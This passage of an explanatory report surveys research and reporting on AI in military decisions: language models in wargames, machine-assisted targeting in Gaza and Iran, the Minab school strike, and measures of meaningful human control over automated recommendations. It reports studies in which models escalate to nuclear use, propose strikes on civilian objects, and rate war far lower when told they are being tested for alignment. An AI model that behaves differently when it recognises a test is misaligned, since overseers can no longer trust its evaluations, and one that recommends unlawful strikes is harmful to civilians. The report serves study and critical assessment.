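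Smaller changes also affect how often models escalate. In Touchent's runs where its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched 93 percent of the time when told to reason in English and 37 percent when told to reason in Japanese. In the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, models chose a nuclear threat or strike 31 percent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. Some of that gap may reflect real differences between the two countries' doctrines.

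Changing only the order of the options sometimes changed a model's recommendation. Jensen and colleagues gave each model every prompt five times, shuffling the options, and all five answers agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. On 24 percent, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs but not in others. A staff officer who disliked the first recommendation could often get a different one by asking again.

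### Comparisons with human experts

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared people and models in the same game. In it, 107 national security experts in 21 teams responded to a crisis in the Taiwan Strait, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 simulated similar teams. The players advised the president, so their task was closer to decision support than Payne's was. They first recommended rules of engagement for a new AI-enabled weapon, and then a response after it misfired and caused Chinese casualties.

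GPT-3.5 chose 13 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, and GPT-4 did so for 8. With so few human teams, the study could easily have missed real differences on those actions. In the first move, GPT-3.5 chose more often than the experts to let the AI weapon fire by itself, and GPT-4 chose more often to let it pick targets for a person to approve. Lamparth and colleagues conclude that the models were more likely to escalate at this stage. But both models also chose "hold fire unless fired upon", an action the researchers class as de-escalatory, more often than the experts did. The second move showed no clear pattern.

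The comparison also depended on how the model simulated a team. The model was less aggressive than the experts when it stated the team's decision directly. When it first wrote out a discussion among the team's members, its choices became more aggressive and closer to the experts' choices.

The president's orders ranked protecting American troops first, limiting damage to the carrier group second and avoiding escalation third. Adding these orders made GPT-3.5 choose to fire on Chinese vessels in about 17 more games out of 100. This fits League and Dawson's suspicion about objectives, although GPT-3.5 is a much older model.

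The human teams often acted aggressively. About 90 percent of those that did so in the first move did so again in the second, and 67 percent of those that had taken a de-escalatory step in the first move acted aggressively in the second. However, the actions counted as aggressive included intelligence gathering and defensive deployments as well as attacks.

Payne contrasts his models with human leaders, who have not used nuclear weapons since 1945. It would be fairer to compare the models with people playing his game, who would also face no real consequences. In the simulated North Korean crisis described earlier, nearly 9 percent of people launched without any AI advice. Some older evidence does support Payne. Lamparth and colleagues cite research on early American wargames in which replacing human players with computer models led to more nuclear use, though those programs were nothing like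 language models.

### Newer models, legal limits and cautious instructions

*Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) tested 20 models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, which are newer than any in Payne's games. Each model, cast as a country's leader, rated its willingness to start a full-scale war from 0 to 100. Chupilkin varied the chance of success, domestic support, civilian deaths, military deaths and economic cost. The average rating was 20.7. When Chupilkin added the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values", it fell to 7.3, and all 20 models' average ratings dropped.

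The sentence also changed what influenced the ratings. The chance of success had the largest effect in 17 of the 20 models without it, while civilian deaths had the largest effect in 12 with it. If models are more restrained whenever they recognize a test, safety tests will overstate how restrained they are in use. But the sentence may have worked partly as an instruction to consider human values, and the experiment can't separate that effect from the effect of recognizing a test.

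Drinkall tested whether GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 stayed within legal limits in 90 simulated conflicts. All three chose to attack civilian objects, which the law of war forbids. Llama averaged 3.47 such strikes per simulation and Gemini 0.90. The models also tolerated more civilian harm as the conflicts went on. Drinkall's casualty measure rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. A commander or lawyer might reject many of these proposals, but the choice of model would affect how many they had to catch. The study compares the models only with one another, so it can't show whether a human staff would have proposed fewer unlawful strikes.

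Better instructions and settings may make language models less likely to escalate. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, reused a 2024 wargame by Rivera and colleagues. All five models escalated in the original game, although peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). When Elbaum and Panter told a small model from Mistral to write down ways of de-escalating before it acted, its average escalation score fell by 57 percent. Lowering the model's temperature, which controls how random its output is, cut the score by up to 48 percent.

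They conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature, but one small model is weak evidence for this. The score also gives a nuclear strike 60 points and a peace initiative minus 2, so the average depends heavily on rare events. The game did not measure whether countries achieved their aims. An instruction that always favors restraint could produce bad advice when a firm response would have deterred an attack.

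### What a test of advice would need

These experiments mostly ask a model to pick actions or rate one, whereas a useful staff paper ranks several options and explains what could go wrong with each. To test the advice models give, researchers could give a model and experienced staff officers the same intelligence file and orders, and ask both for such a paper. Reviewers who didn't know who wrote each paper could then record whether it included waiting and negotiating, how high it ranked them, and whether it described the risks of force fairly.

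The researchers would also need to change one thing at a time. League and Dawson propose a few hundred runs of one model in one scenario, varying only whether the model has a set goal and whether it chooses from a menu. Adding a deadline to an otherwise identical scenario would isolate the deadline's effect, which Payne's games could not do. Jensen and colleagues add that any system in real use needs its own tests, because its instructions, documents and tools may make it behave differently from the underlying model. They also want studies of whether a model's tendencies alter people's decisions. Those studies would need commanders to choose from the papers, since commanders might ignore an aggressive first option or ask for one that was missing.

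Force should be justified in some of the scenarios. Otherwise a model that always recommended waiting would get a perfect score. Choosing those scenarios is difficult because experts can disagree sharply about nuclear crises. Jensen and colleagues left out a human comparison because, given this disagreement, a fair one would need answers from a wide range of people.

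## What is known about machine-assisted targeting in Gaza and Iran?

Israel in Gaza and the United States in Iran have used targeting software on a scale that no experiment can match, but neither government has published the records that would show how it affected particular strikes. Outsiders rely on official statements, a few named officers, anonymous insiders and inference. Even accurate accounts can leave gaps, because a spokesperson may describe the rules without revealing whether anyone followed them, and an anonymous officer may know only what one unit did.

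### Gospel and Lavender

According to press reports, Israel's Gospel system recommends buildings and other structures to attack, while Lavender identifies people. The main account of Lavender is an April 2024 article by the journalist Yuval Abraham in +972 Magazine, which Israeli and Palestinian journalists run. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told him that Lavender rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. Early in the war, it had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. One officer recalled spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the person was a man. A program called Where's Daddy? then alerted officers when a marked man entered his home, where the military often bombed him.

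The officers also told Abraham that the military had checked a sample of Lavender's results and found about 10 percent of them wrong. If the sample was representative, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people. That isn't an estimate of deaths, because Israel did not attack everyone on the list, and the attacks on homes also killed relatives and neighbors whom no software had marked.

The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is a militant. It described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack. Under the military's stated procedures, analysts must examine each target independently, legal advisers and senior intelligence officers review it, and a commander decides.

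The military's denial and the officers' testimony about the software may differ partly in wording. A database that combines many kinds of intelligence about a person could also generate a score, and the military might not call that AI. On human review, the military described what its rules require, while the officers described what they remembered doing. Neither account establishes how carefully the military as a whole checked 37,000 names.

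### Short reviews or low thresholds?

Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were "likely incorrect". Citing Elizabeth Dwoskin's 2024 reporting for the Washington Post, they write that the use of Lavender instead reflected the confidence levels that Israeli commanders accepted. They make this point in a footnote and don't explain what the earlier reports got wrong, so it is a reason to treat those reports cautiously but doesn't refute them. Both accounts could be true, since a commander in a hurry might accept low confidence levels and quick reviews.

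The confidence level a commander accepts can greatly affect the number of mistakes. In a hypothetical case, well-calibrated software gives 10,000 people scores above 90 percent, averaging 95, and another 10,000 people scores between 70 and 90 percent, averaging 80. A commander who accepts only scores above 90 gets a list with about 500 mistakes. Lowering the threshold to 70 doubles the length of the list but raises the number of mistakes to about 2,500, five times as many. The software is the same in both cases, and an officer who approves everyone above the threshold is following the commander's policy.

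If that is what happened in Gaza, automation bias is a poor explanation for the mistakes. The commanders would have known that some of the people on the list were not militants and accepted it. The experiment with Israeli personnel described earlier, which found no automation bias, can't rule this out, because it tested individual judgments, not the effect of senior officers deciding in advance which scores are good enough.

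### The Maven Smart System

The main American system grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 because its drones were collecting far more video than analysts could watch. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that the version at CENTCOM drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Computer-vision models search drone and satellite images and draw a yellow box around anything that looks like a target. An operator can then use the same program to select a box, compare the available weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, order the attack and watch the result.

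Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said that analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analyzing it. If Maven does the gathering, they could spend much more time on judgment. CSIS, a think tank, concludes that Maven can speed up targeting decisions without making them less rigorous, but it relied heavily on company documents, public demonstrations and interviews. These sources are better evidence of what Maven can do than of how carefully people use it in a war.

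The most quoted measure of Maven's efficiency comes from exercises by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that a targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of a cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000 staff. Kahn and colleagues describe this as a hundredfold cut in the time needed, but the figures compare staff numbers, not time. Probasco left out details of the system because the military was still using it, so outsiders can't check how the Army compared the two cells. The exercises ended with troops firing at practice targets, where a mistake could not kill civilians. They are good evidence that Maven saves labor, but they don't measure how many mistakes 20 people would make in a real city.

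The corps' leaders hoped to reach 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour, including decisions to reject a target. At that rate, the results would depend heavily on the quality of the software's suggestions. Pentagon data from a 2024 Bloomberg report, quoted by Air Force Times, put Maven's accuracy in identifying objects at roughly 60 percent, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility. Those figures are old, and the models have probably improved since then.

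### Maven and Claude in the war with Iran

The United States and Israel began attacking Iran on 28 February 2026. According to CSIS, Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what had been possible before. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that, by the White House's count, American forces had struck more than 13,000 targets after 38 days, or about 340 a day.

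These totals count targets that American forces hit, whether or not software found them. Albergotti (2026) writes in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that the United States had been compiling lists of fixed Iranian sites for decades. Maven could have matched weapons to those sites much faster without adding any new sites. The high rate on the first day would fit that explanation, because a military can prepare its opening strikes long in advance. The totals also provide no evidence about escalation, since leaders had already decided to go to war.

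Language models seem to have had a supporting role. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes Anthropic's Claude as an add-on to Maven that helps operators use the rest of the system and does not directly recommend targets. The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* also reports that Claude does not directly create targets, but that it works with Maven to identify "points of interest" for intelligence officers. If officers look mainly at the points Claude helped pick, it affects what becomes a target even though a person makes the nomination.

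The Pentagon has not published how long anyone spent reviewing a target in Iran. Admiral Cooper's remark about the time AI saves concerned processing information, not human review. Albergotti comes closest to giving a figure, reporting that reviewers would have looked over planned targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. Within that period, the review itself could have lasted an hour or a few seconds.

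### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. Airwars (2026), which records civilian harm, counts at least 157 dead, most of them children. Iranian state media reported 182. The United States has not formally accepted responsibility, saying only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on a neighboring Revolutionary Guard base. But an unnamed official told NPR in March that a preliminary assessment had found the United States at fault, according to Michigan Public (2026).

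Outdated data almost certainly contributed to the strike on the school. The building had once been part of the base, and the Defense Intelligence Agency's records still labeled it a military target, as The New York Times reported in March. In September, Bloomberg published a longer account from officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), published in a newsletter hostile to the administration, summarizes that account. Walls had cut the school off from the base by 2017, and a 2018 satellite image showed a soccer pitch and playground markings. An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main intelligence database.

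It is much less clear how much the software contributed. Albergotti's sources, former officials and unnamed people familiar with the campaign, blamed the people who had built the target lists. He thought AI would probably not have made this mistake, because it could have compared old and new images or found the school with an internet search. That is a fair defense against the charge that AI invented the target, but it leaves open whether people relied on software to catch errors in the lists.

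According to Bloomberg's sources, as relayed by Erfan, Maven had cut the work of building and checking target lists from hours to minutes, and some CENTCOM personnel expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. It did not flag the file on Minab. Despite the newsletter's headline, the sources blamed AI only in part, alongside bad intelligence and staff cuts. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". If nobody had told the staff this, they were relying on a check that did not exist. That would be an error of omission, but whether it was automation bias depends on what reason they had to expect the check.

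CNN's sources described nearly the opposite problem, in which people trusted the machine too little. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, three of them said that the Pentagon's target-development platform had repeatedly warned users to re-verify old intelligence, and that the military ignored the warnings for "expediency". Two blamed senior commanders, according to Harici, a Turkish outlet.

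The two accounts can both be right. The warnings may have concerned only the file's age, while the staff expected Maven to detect that the file conflicted with newer images. Many files on Iran were probably old, and people tend to dismiss a warning that appears on a large share of the files they open. But this explanation is a guess, and only the system's logs could confirm it.

Defense One infers from the strike at Minab that Maven made targeting faster than people could check it. This is plausible, since more than 1,000 targets in a day leaves little time to check each one. But the record had already been wrong for about nine years, so speed did not create the error, though it could have removed the last chance to catch it. A slower campaign might have used the same record. Long before Maven, databases with the wrong location for the Chinese embassy contributed to NATO's mistaken strike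 in Belgrade.

After the strike, CENTCOM, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the software. It can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which also relays Bloomberg's reporting. It still can't correct the military's main databases. The changes suggest that software could have caught this mistake, but they also give users more reason to assume that it will catch future mistakes.

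Officials insist that Maven does not select targets and that commanders make the decision. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that retired general David Petraeus thinks a person made the final decision in that strike, and cites a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the site. Both can be true, because a commander can approve a target that software has recommended from a faulty list. It matters more whether the commander had any reason to doubt the list. The Pentagon's inquiry might answer that, but it was still unpublished in late October 2026.

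### The argument from restraint

The legal scholars Yuval Shany and Yahli Shereshevsky are worried about what happens when armies make no mistakes like the one in Minab, where a building was misidentified. They begin by noting that the law of war forbids some attacks but does not require an army to attack every lawful target. Armies have often left lawful targets alone, sometimes for moral or practical reasons and sometimes because they lacked the means to attack them all. Finding a target took skilled people a long time, so the shortage of such people limited the destruction.

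Software removes the limit that analysts' speed sets on the number of targets. In Shereshevsky's example, analysts might find 100 lawful targets in a year, while an AI system finds 50 a day, or 18,250 a year. Suppose commanders expect each strike to kill two civilians, and their lawyers reasonably judge every strike proportionate, meaning that the civilian harm is not excessive compared with the military advantage. A hundred strikes would kill about 200 civilians, and 18,250 strikes would kill about 36,500. Every strike could still be lawful, because lawyers judge proportionality one attack at a time.

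A careful reviewer would not solve this problem. Someone who checked each target thoroughly and rejected every unlawful one would still approve all 18,250.

The law might limit the total more than this example suggests. As an army destroys the most valuable targets, those that remain should offer less military advantage, so the same two deaths become harder to justify. How much this helps depends on how strictly lawyers apply the rule, which Shereshevsky notes leaves them broad discretion. He and Shany discuss, as one response, presuming a software-assisted strike illegal if the expected civilian harm passes a fixed threshold, or allowing such strikes only against high-value targets. Shereshevsky accepts that "high value" is hard to define and that a fixed threshold could encourage an enemy to hide among civilians.

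There is some on-the-record testimony that software expands the list of targets. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the Israeli military, told the news site Ynet in 2023 that Israel used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza. During the fighting of May 2021, he said, a new machine produced 100 a day, and Israel attacked half of them. He was comparing ordinary years with a short war, when analysts would have found targets faster anyway, so the software can't account for the whole increase. Because half of the new targets were not attacked, finding targets was no longer the only limit on attacks.

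### Software or policy?

Shereshevsky acknowledges that the argument is theoretical and not yet supported by data. He also raises the most serious doubt about it, which is whether two sides that hate each other would cause much less destruction without the software. An army determined to destroy as much as it lawfully can might assign more analysts to the work instead.

There is evidence that policy mattered in both wars. Abraham's sources said that Israeli commanders allowed strikes on junior militants that they expected to kill as many as 15 or 20 civilians. Commanders also made the decision to bomb men in their homes, although software could report when they had gone there. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026), which draws on more than a dozen current and former national security personnel, reports that U.S. officials made it easier to authorize lethal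 force and widened the categories of targets. In 2025, officials also ended a program that called for mapping where civilians were before an attack. Bloomberg's sources said that CENTCOM's civilian-harm team had shrunk from ten people to one, and that no civilian-harm official had reviewed the Minab site.

Human Rights Watch's *Addressing artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2026) argues that a military that deliberately shortens the time for checking targets can't use lack of time as an excuse. Software can also make it easier to adopt a policy of shorter checks. *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) reports that the Pentagon cut civilian protection staff and developed an AI assistant to speed up the work.

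Policy and software can have more effect together than separately. For example, an air force might have enough weapons for 40 strikes a day. Its analysts find 10 lawful targets a day without software and 50 with it. Commanders approve at most 8 strikes a day under strict rules and every lawful target under loose ones. Starting from strict rules and no software, adding software leaves the total at 8 strikes a day, loosening the rules raises it to 10, and doing both raises it to 40.

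| Strikes per day | Without software | With software |
|---|---|---|
| Strict rules | 8 | 8 |
| Loose rules | 10 | 40 |

Software adds no strikes under strict rules and 30 under loose ones. Loosening the rules adds 2 strikes without software and 32 with it. Most of the increase requires both changes, so nobody could sensibly divide the blame for it between software and policy. Under strict rules, the software might reduce harm, because commanders could pick the 8 targets with the fewest civilians nearby from a list of 50 instead of 10.

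Comparing Gaza before and after October 2023 can't isolate the effect of targeting software, because Hamas's attack changed Israel's aims, its rules and the scale of the fighting while the military was also relying more on software. The American record has the same weakness, because the Pentagon was expanding Maven while it was dismantling its protections for civilians.

A better comparison would follow units that fought in the same war under the same rules but received the software at different times. If strikes and civilian deaths rose in each unit soon after it got the software, but not in units still waiting for it, the software would be the likely cause. To measure the effect of policy, researchers would need to study a rule change, such as a lower limit on expected civilian deaths, among units that already had the software. They would have to allow for the likelihood that units in the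 heaviest fighting get new equipment first.

They would also need to know why each lawful target went unattacked. If commanders mostly lacked the weapons or chose to hold back, finding more targets would change little. If commanders usually attacked everything on the list and then waited for more, Shany and Shereshevsky would be right that slow human work had limited the destruction.

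## When does human approval become nominal?

Much of the dispute over Gaza concerns how many seconds officers spent on each target. Time alone is a poor measure of control, because a long review can be useless and a short one can catch an obvious mistake. It is more informative to compare how often a person rejects the machine's wrong recommendations with how often they reject its right ones:

J = P(reject | wrong) − P(reject | right)

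Statisticians use the same quantity, called Youden's index (J), to evaluate medical tests. J is 1 for a reviewer who rejects every wrong recommendation and no right ones, and 0 for a reviewer who rejects right and wrong recommendations at the same rate. A reviewer with a J of 0 has only nominal control, even if they reject recommendations often.

### A thousand recommendations

Suppose software recommends 1,000 strikes, and 100 of the recommendations are wrong. A 30-minute review rejects 80 percent of the wrong ones and 5 percent of the right ones, while a 20-second review rejects 5 percent of each. These rates are assumptions, and no measured rates have been published for Gaza or Iran.

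| Reviewer | J | Wrong strikes approved | Right strikes approved | Share of approved strikes that are wrong | Working time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 100 | 900 | 10% | Almost none |
| Tosses a coin | 0 | 50 | 450 | 10% | Almost none |
| Spends 20 seconds | 0 | 95 | 855 | 10% | Under 6 hours |
| Spends 30 minutes | 0.75 | 20 | 855 | 2.3% | 500 hours |

The coin tosser refuses half of all proposed strikes and looks far stricter than the 20-second reviewer, but neither reviewer's approval makes a strike more likely to be right. The odds that an approved strike is wrong are the original odds, here 1 to 9, multiplied by P(approve | wrong) / P(approve | right). When J is zero, that ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. For the 30-minute review, the ratio is 0.20 / 0.95, which cuts the odds to about 1 to 43.

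A review can have a positive J and still do more harm than good. The 30-minute review prevents 80 wrong strikes but also 45 right ones, and if those 45 would have hit incoming missiles, the ship would be better off without the review. J also depends on what counts as a wrong strike. A military lawyer may have a good estimate of civilian harm but no evidence of who is in the building except the software's identification. That lawyer may be good at rejecting disproportionate strikes but unable to catch mistaken identities, so their control over the second kind of error is nominal.

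In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018) propose a different measure, the person's share in determining the outcome. This share is the fraction of the uncertainty about whether the weapon fires that remains once the machine's classification is known. It equals H(*Z*|*Y*) / H(*Z*), where *Z* is whether the weapon fires, *Y* is the machine's classification, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty.

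This measures influence rather than judgment. In the example above, the software recommended a strike all 1,000 times, so its recommendations don't help predict which strikes the coin tosser will approve. The coin tosser's share is therefore 100 percent, although their J is zero. Douer and Meyer's own calculations avoid this problem because they assume a rational operator, but it would arise if a military used the measure to certify real operators.

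### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer needs time to find signs of an error. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats oversight as a search for such signs, which must be accessible, observable and timely. For example, a photograph that would show playground markings cannot help a reviewer prevent a strike if it arrives afterward.

The reviewer also needs separate evidence that could contradict the machine when it is wrong. Someone who sees only a label and a confidence score can reject low scores, but can't tell which high scores are mistaken. The operator in Douer and Meyer's model does have separate information, but if the machine is more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from harmless objects, the operator's share falls below 20 percent. If it is more than three times as good, the share is close to zero. A rational person should usually follow a much more accurate machine,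 but this means that adding the person contributes very little to accuracy.

Skill is the third requirement. In *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), Bode and Watts, who cataloged 28 air defense systems, argue that operators must understand both the situation around them and how a system makes targeting decisions, including its known weaknesses. They add that operators must be able to scrutinize the machine's decisions and abort an attack.

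An operator can have all of this and still approve nearly everything if refusing is bad for their career, so freedom to refuse without penalty is a separate condition. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) uses signal detection theory to separate how much evidence a person requires before acting on a doubt from how well they can tell right advice from wrong. Suppose the 30-minute reviewer's commander demands a written defense of every refusal, and the reviewer becomes so reluctant to refuse that they reject only 0.1 percent of right recommendations instead of 5 percent. Under the standard version of the theory, a reviewer with the same ability would now reject only about 27 percent of the wrong ones. J would fall from 0.75 to 0.27, and 73 wrong strikes would go ahead instead of 20.

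### How approval and veto fail

| What is missing | Approval mode | Veto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Staff approve recommendations unread, or a real attack succeeds while they read | The weapon fires before anyone has finished checking |
| Independent evidence | Consent repeats the machine's label | Nothing on the screen gives a reason to intervene |
| Skill | The reviewer accepts a plausible mistake | The operator doesn't notice the mistake, or can't take over |
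| Freedom to refuse | Refusals need a defense and approvals don't | The operator answers for any missile that gets through after a veto |

When people do nothing, J is zero in both modes, although approval mode then rejects every recommendation and veto mode rejects none.

Suppose the staff in the earlier example have only 50 hours, enough to review 100 randomly chosen recommendations for 30 minutes each. In approval mode, the 900 they don't review lapse, so about 2 wrong strikes and 86 right ones go ahead. In veto mode, those 900 proceed, so about 92 wrong strikes and 896 right ones go ahead. J is 0.075 in both cases. Douer and Meyer likewise find that the human share can be the same in either mode, though their model leaves out time. The choice of mode greatly affects which mistakes the staff risk, but it doesn't improve their judgment.

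Few commanders would let 900 recommendations lapse. They would more likely tell the staff to hurry, cutting each review from 30 minutes to 20 seconds. Someone would still sign off on each strike, but approval mode would then produce almost the same strikes as veto mode.

A person in veto mode must also decide when to step in. Dekker and Woods, in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, studied this problem in air traffic control, where planners wanted aircraft to choose their own routes and controllers to handle only the exceptions. They gave working controllers, pilots and dispatchers a series of imaginary future incidents to resolve together. Controllers found it hard to justify stepping in early, because little had gone wrong yet and intervention reduced capacity, but stepping in late was hard to carry out because they had to take over in the middle of a deteriorating situation. Dekker and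 Woods also recall steel plants in the 1970s, where supervisors of new automatic controls were unsure how their actions would interact with the machine's corrections and often let faults grow. An air defense crew faces the same dilemma with far less time to decide.

### What time pressure does to reliance

People generally rely more on advice when hurried, but that isn't always a mistake. In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009) had people look for targets in a simulated drone task with an automated aid. Those under time pressure depended on the aid more, which improved results when it was highly reliable and worsened them when it was not. If an aid is right 95 percent of the time and a person alone 80 percent, someone too rushed to second-guess the aid may well do better, even though their control would be nominal.

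The timing of the advice matters too. *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids* (Rieger and Manzey, 2020) reports two experiments in which people screened X-rays of luggage for either 4.5 or 9 seconds. When the aid gave its advice first, the shorter time hurt performance as much as it did for people working alone. When the advice came after people had looked for themselves, the shorter time hurt only those without an aid. Even then, adding the human check usually made the result less accurate than the aid would have been by itself.

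Explaining automated advice doesn't seem to offset the effect of time pressure. Tatasciore and Loft, in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, asked people to accept or reject advice about which uncrewed vehicle to send on a mission. People decided more accurately when they had more information about the reasons for the advice. Cutting the time to decide from 25 seconds to 12 made them less accurate, and the extra information did not prevent this.

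*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) found that explanations helped people more by leading them to accept right advice than by leading them to reject wrong advice. J has a limitation here because it counts both improvements equally. If the 30-minute reviewer stopped rejecting right recommendations, J would rise from 0.75 to 0.80 without preventing any more wrong strikes. Anyone using J should therefore report both of the rates behind it.

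In a similar experiment in the 2024 paper, 131 students used an aid that was right 75 percent of the time. For some students, the aid also labeled each piece of advice "somewhat" or "highly" confident. When the label was "somewhat" confident, they rejected more of the wrong advice but also more of the right advice. Overall, the labels didn't make their decisions more accurate.

Wrong advice from an AI can mislead even experts. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology professionals estimated the percentage of tumor cells in 20 images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI's estimates. For half of the images, they had only ten seconds per image. Wrong advice turned a correct answer into an incorrect one in 19 of 280 assessments with the time limit and 19 of 280 without it, so time pressure did not make this error more common. But the experts gave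 the AI's figure more weight under time pressure, and when wrong advice led them to an incorrect answer, their estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the time limit and 19 points without it. This comparison of error sizes rests on few cases, and the researchers did not test it statistically. Across all the images, the AI made the experts more accurate.

The size of an error matters when software estimates how many civilians a strike will kill, but it has no meaning for a yes-or-no identification. A rushed officer might drift toward the software's estimate without consciously accepting it.

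The closest military experiment can't settle the question. Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, had 36 Belgian cadets and officers play drone operators, with and without AI advice, and with 15 or 4 seconds to decide. They report an effect on attack rates only for the type of scenario. Participants attacked in 96 percent of the scenarios where the case for attacking was clear and in 60 percent of the morally difficult ones. The paper doesn't separate right from wrong advice, so J can't be calculated. *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support* (2009) describes a missile-planning experiment in which people used the automation more often under time pressure but didn't significantly change their strategy.

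Most of the experiments with a stated deadline compared short deadlines with each other, and the pathology experiment compared a ten-second countdown with no countdown. None compared 20 seconds with 30 minutes, so the experiments support the direction of the effect in the invented example but not its numbers.

### Losing the skill slowly

Control can also become nominal over years, even without time pressure. Hawley and colleagues, in their report for the Army, cite the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's worry that automated systems were "riding on the skills" of people who had once done the work by hand. Those people can tell when a machine's answer looks wrong because they remember producing such answers themselves. Their successors lack that experience because they have only watched the machine. Crews can also lose the habit of working together, since automation leaves them less to discuss.

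Simulator practice helps, but instructors can't simulate a fault that nobody has discovered. Crews also can't stay alert just by watching. Hawley and colleagues cite research in which even highly motivated people struggled to monitor a display effectively for more than about half an hour when little was happening.

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, tested aids with different degrees of automation in a simulated control task. People who had used the most automated aid had trouble returning to manual work. People can therefore lose some skill within a single experiment, although a laboratory task is weak evidence of how fast this happens in a career.

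The decline is hard to notice because results may be improving at the same time. In a hypothetical case, better software reduces the wrong recommendations in every 1,000 from 100 to 10. The old 30-minute reviewers let 20 of the 100 errors through. Their successors, who have had little to catch, now reject 5 percent of recommendations whether right or wrong, so they let through 9 or 10 of the 10 errors. Anyone counting mistaken strikes would conclude that oversight had improved. If the enemy then changed its tactics and the software made 200 errors, the new reviewers would let 190 through, compared with 40 for the old ones.

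### Petrov's false alarm

Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, is the usual example of a human who overruled a machine. On 26 September 1983 he was on duty in a bunker near Moscow that received data from new early-warning satellites. The computer reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more, and rated the warning as highly reliable. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. Investigators later blamed sunlight reflecting off high clouds. Most of what is known about his reasoning comes from interviews he gave years afterward.

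Petrov had only minutes, but that was enough time to think. He knew that an American first strike would probably involve hundreds of missiles, since five would leave the Soviet Union able to retaliate. This knowledge came from outside the warning system, and it made the computer's count of five evidence of a false alarm. Invented figures can illustrate his reasoning. Suppose that 1 in 100 real attacks would begin with so few missiles, but 90 in 100 false alarms would show so few. A count that low would then be 90 times as likely in a false alarm as in a real attack.

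His other evidence was weaker. Ground radars had not confirmed the launches, but they could not have detected real missiles at first either, because the missiles would still have been below the horizon. He also doubted the satellites, which were new and, he thought, had gone into service too early. His training as an engineer made him better placed than most officers to have such doubts. Still, he later put the chance of a real attack at about 50 percent.

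Petrov had less authority than the legend suggests. His job was to tell his superiors what the warning meant. He could not launch anything and was not approving a launch, and his superiors could have waited for the radars whatever he reported. Nobody knows whether a different report would have led to war. His freedom to dissent was also limited. He reported his own conclusion, but his superiors later reprimanded him for failing to keep his log during the alarm.

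Petrov's one correct refusal can't establish a positive J, because an officer who dismissed every warning would also have been right that night. Better evidence is that his reasons depended on the details of the warning. A report of 500 missiles would have removed his main objection. But the same reasoning might have led him to dismiss a real attack with five missiles, perhaps aimed at the Soviet leadership.

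### Who takes the blame?

An approver who can't affect the outcome may serve mainly to take the blame for it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the human operator, in Elish's account, absorbs the blame for an accident and so protects the machine and the organization behind it. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979 and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, after which public attention focused more on the operators' errors than on the systems that had confused them.

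Douer and Meyer apply the term to people who must decide from automated information that they can't evaluate independently. They also describe a double bind in which someone is responsible for a result but lacks the authority to control it. An officer who must sign for every strike but can't delay one to request another image would be in that position.

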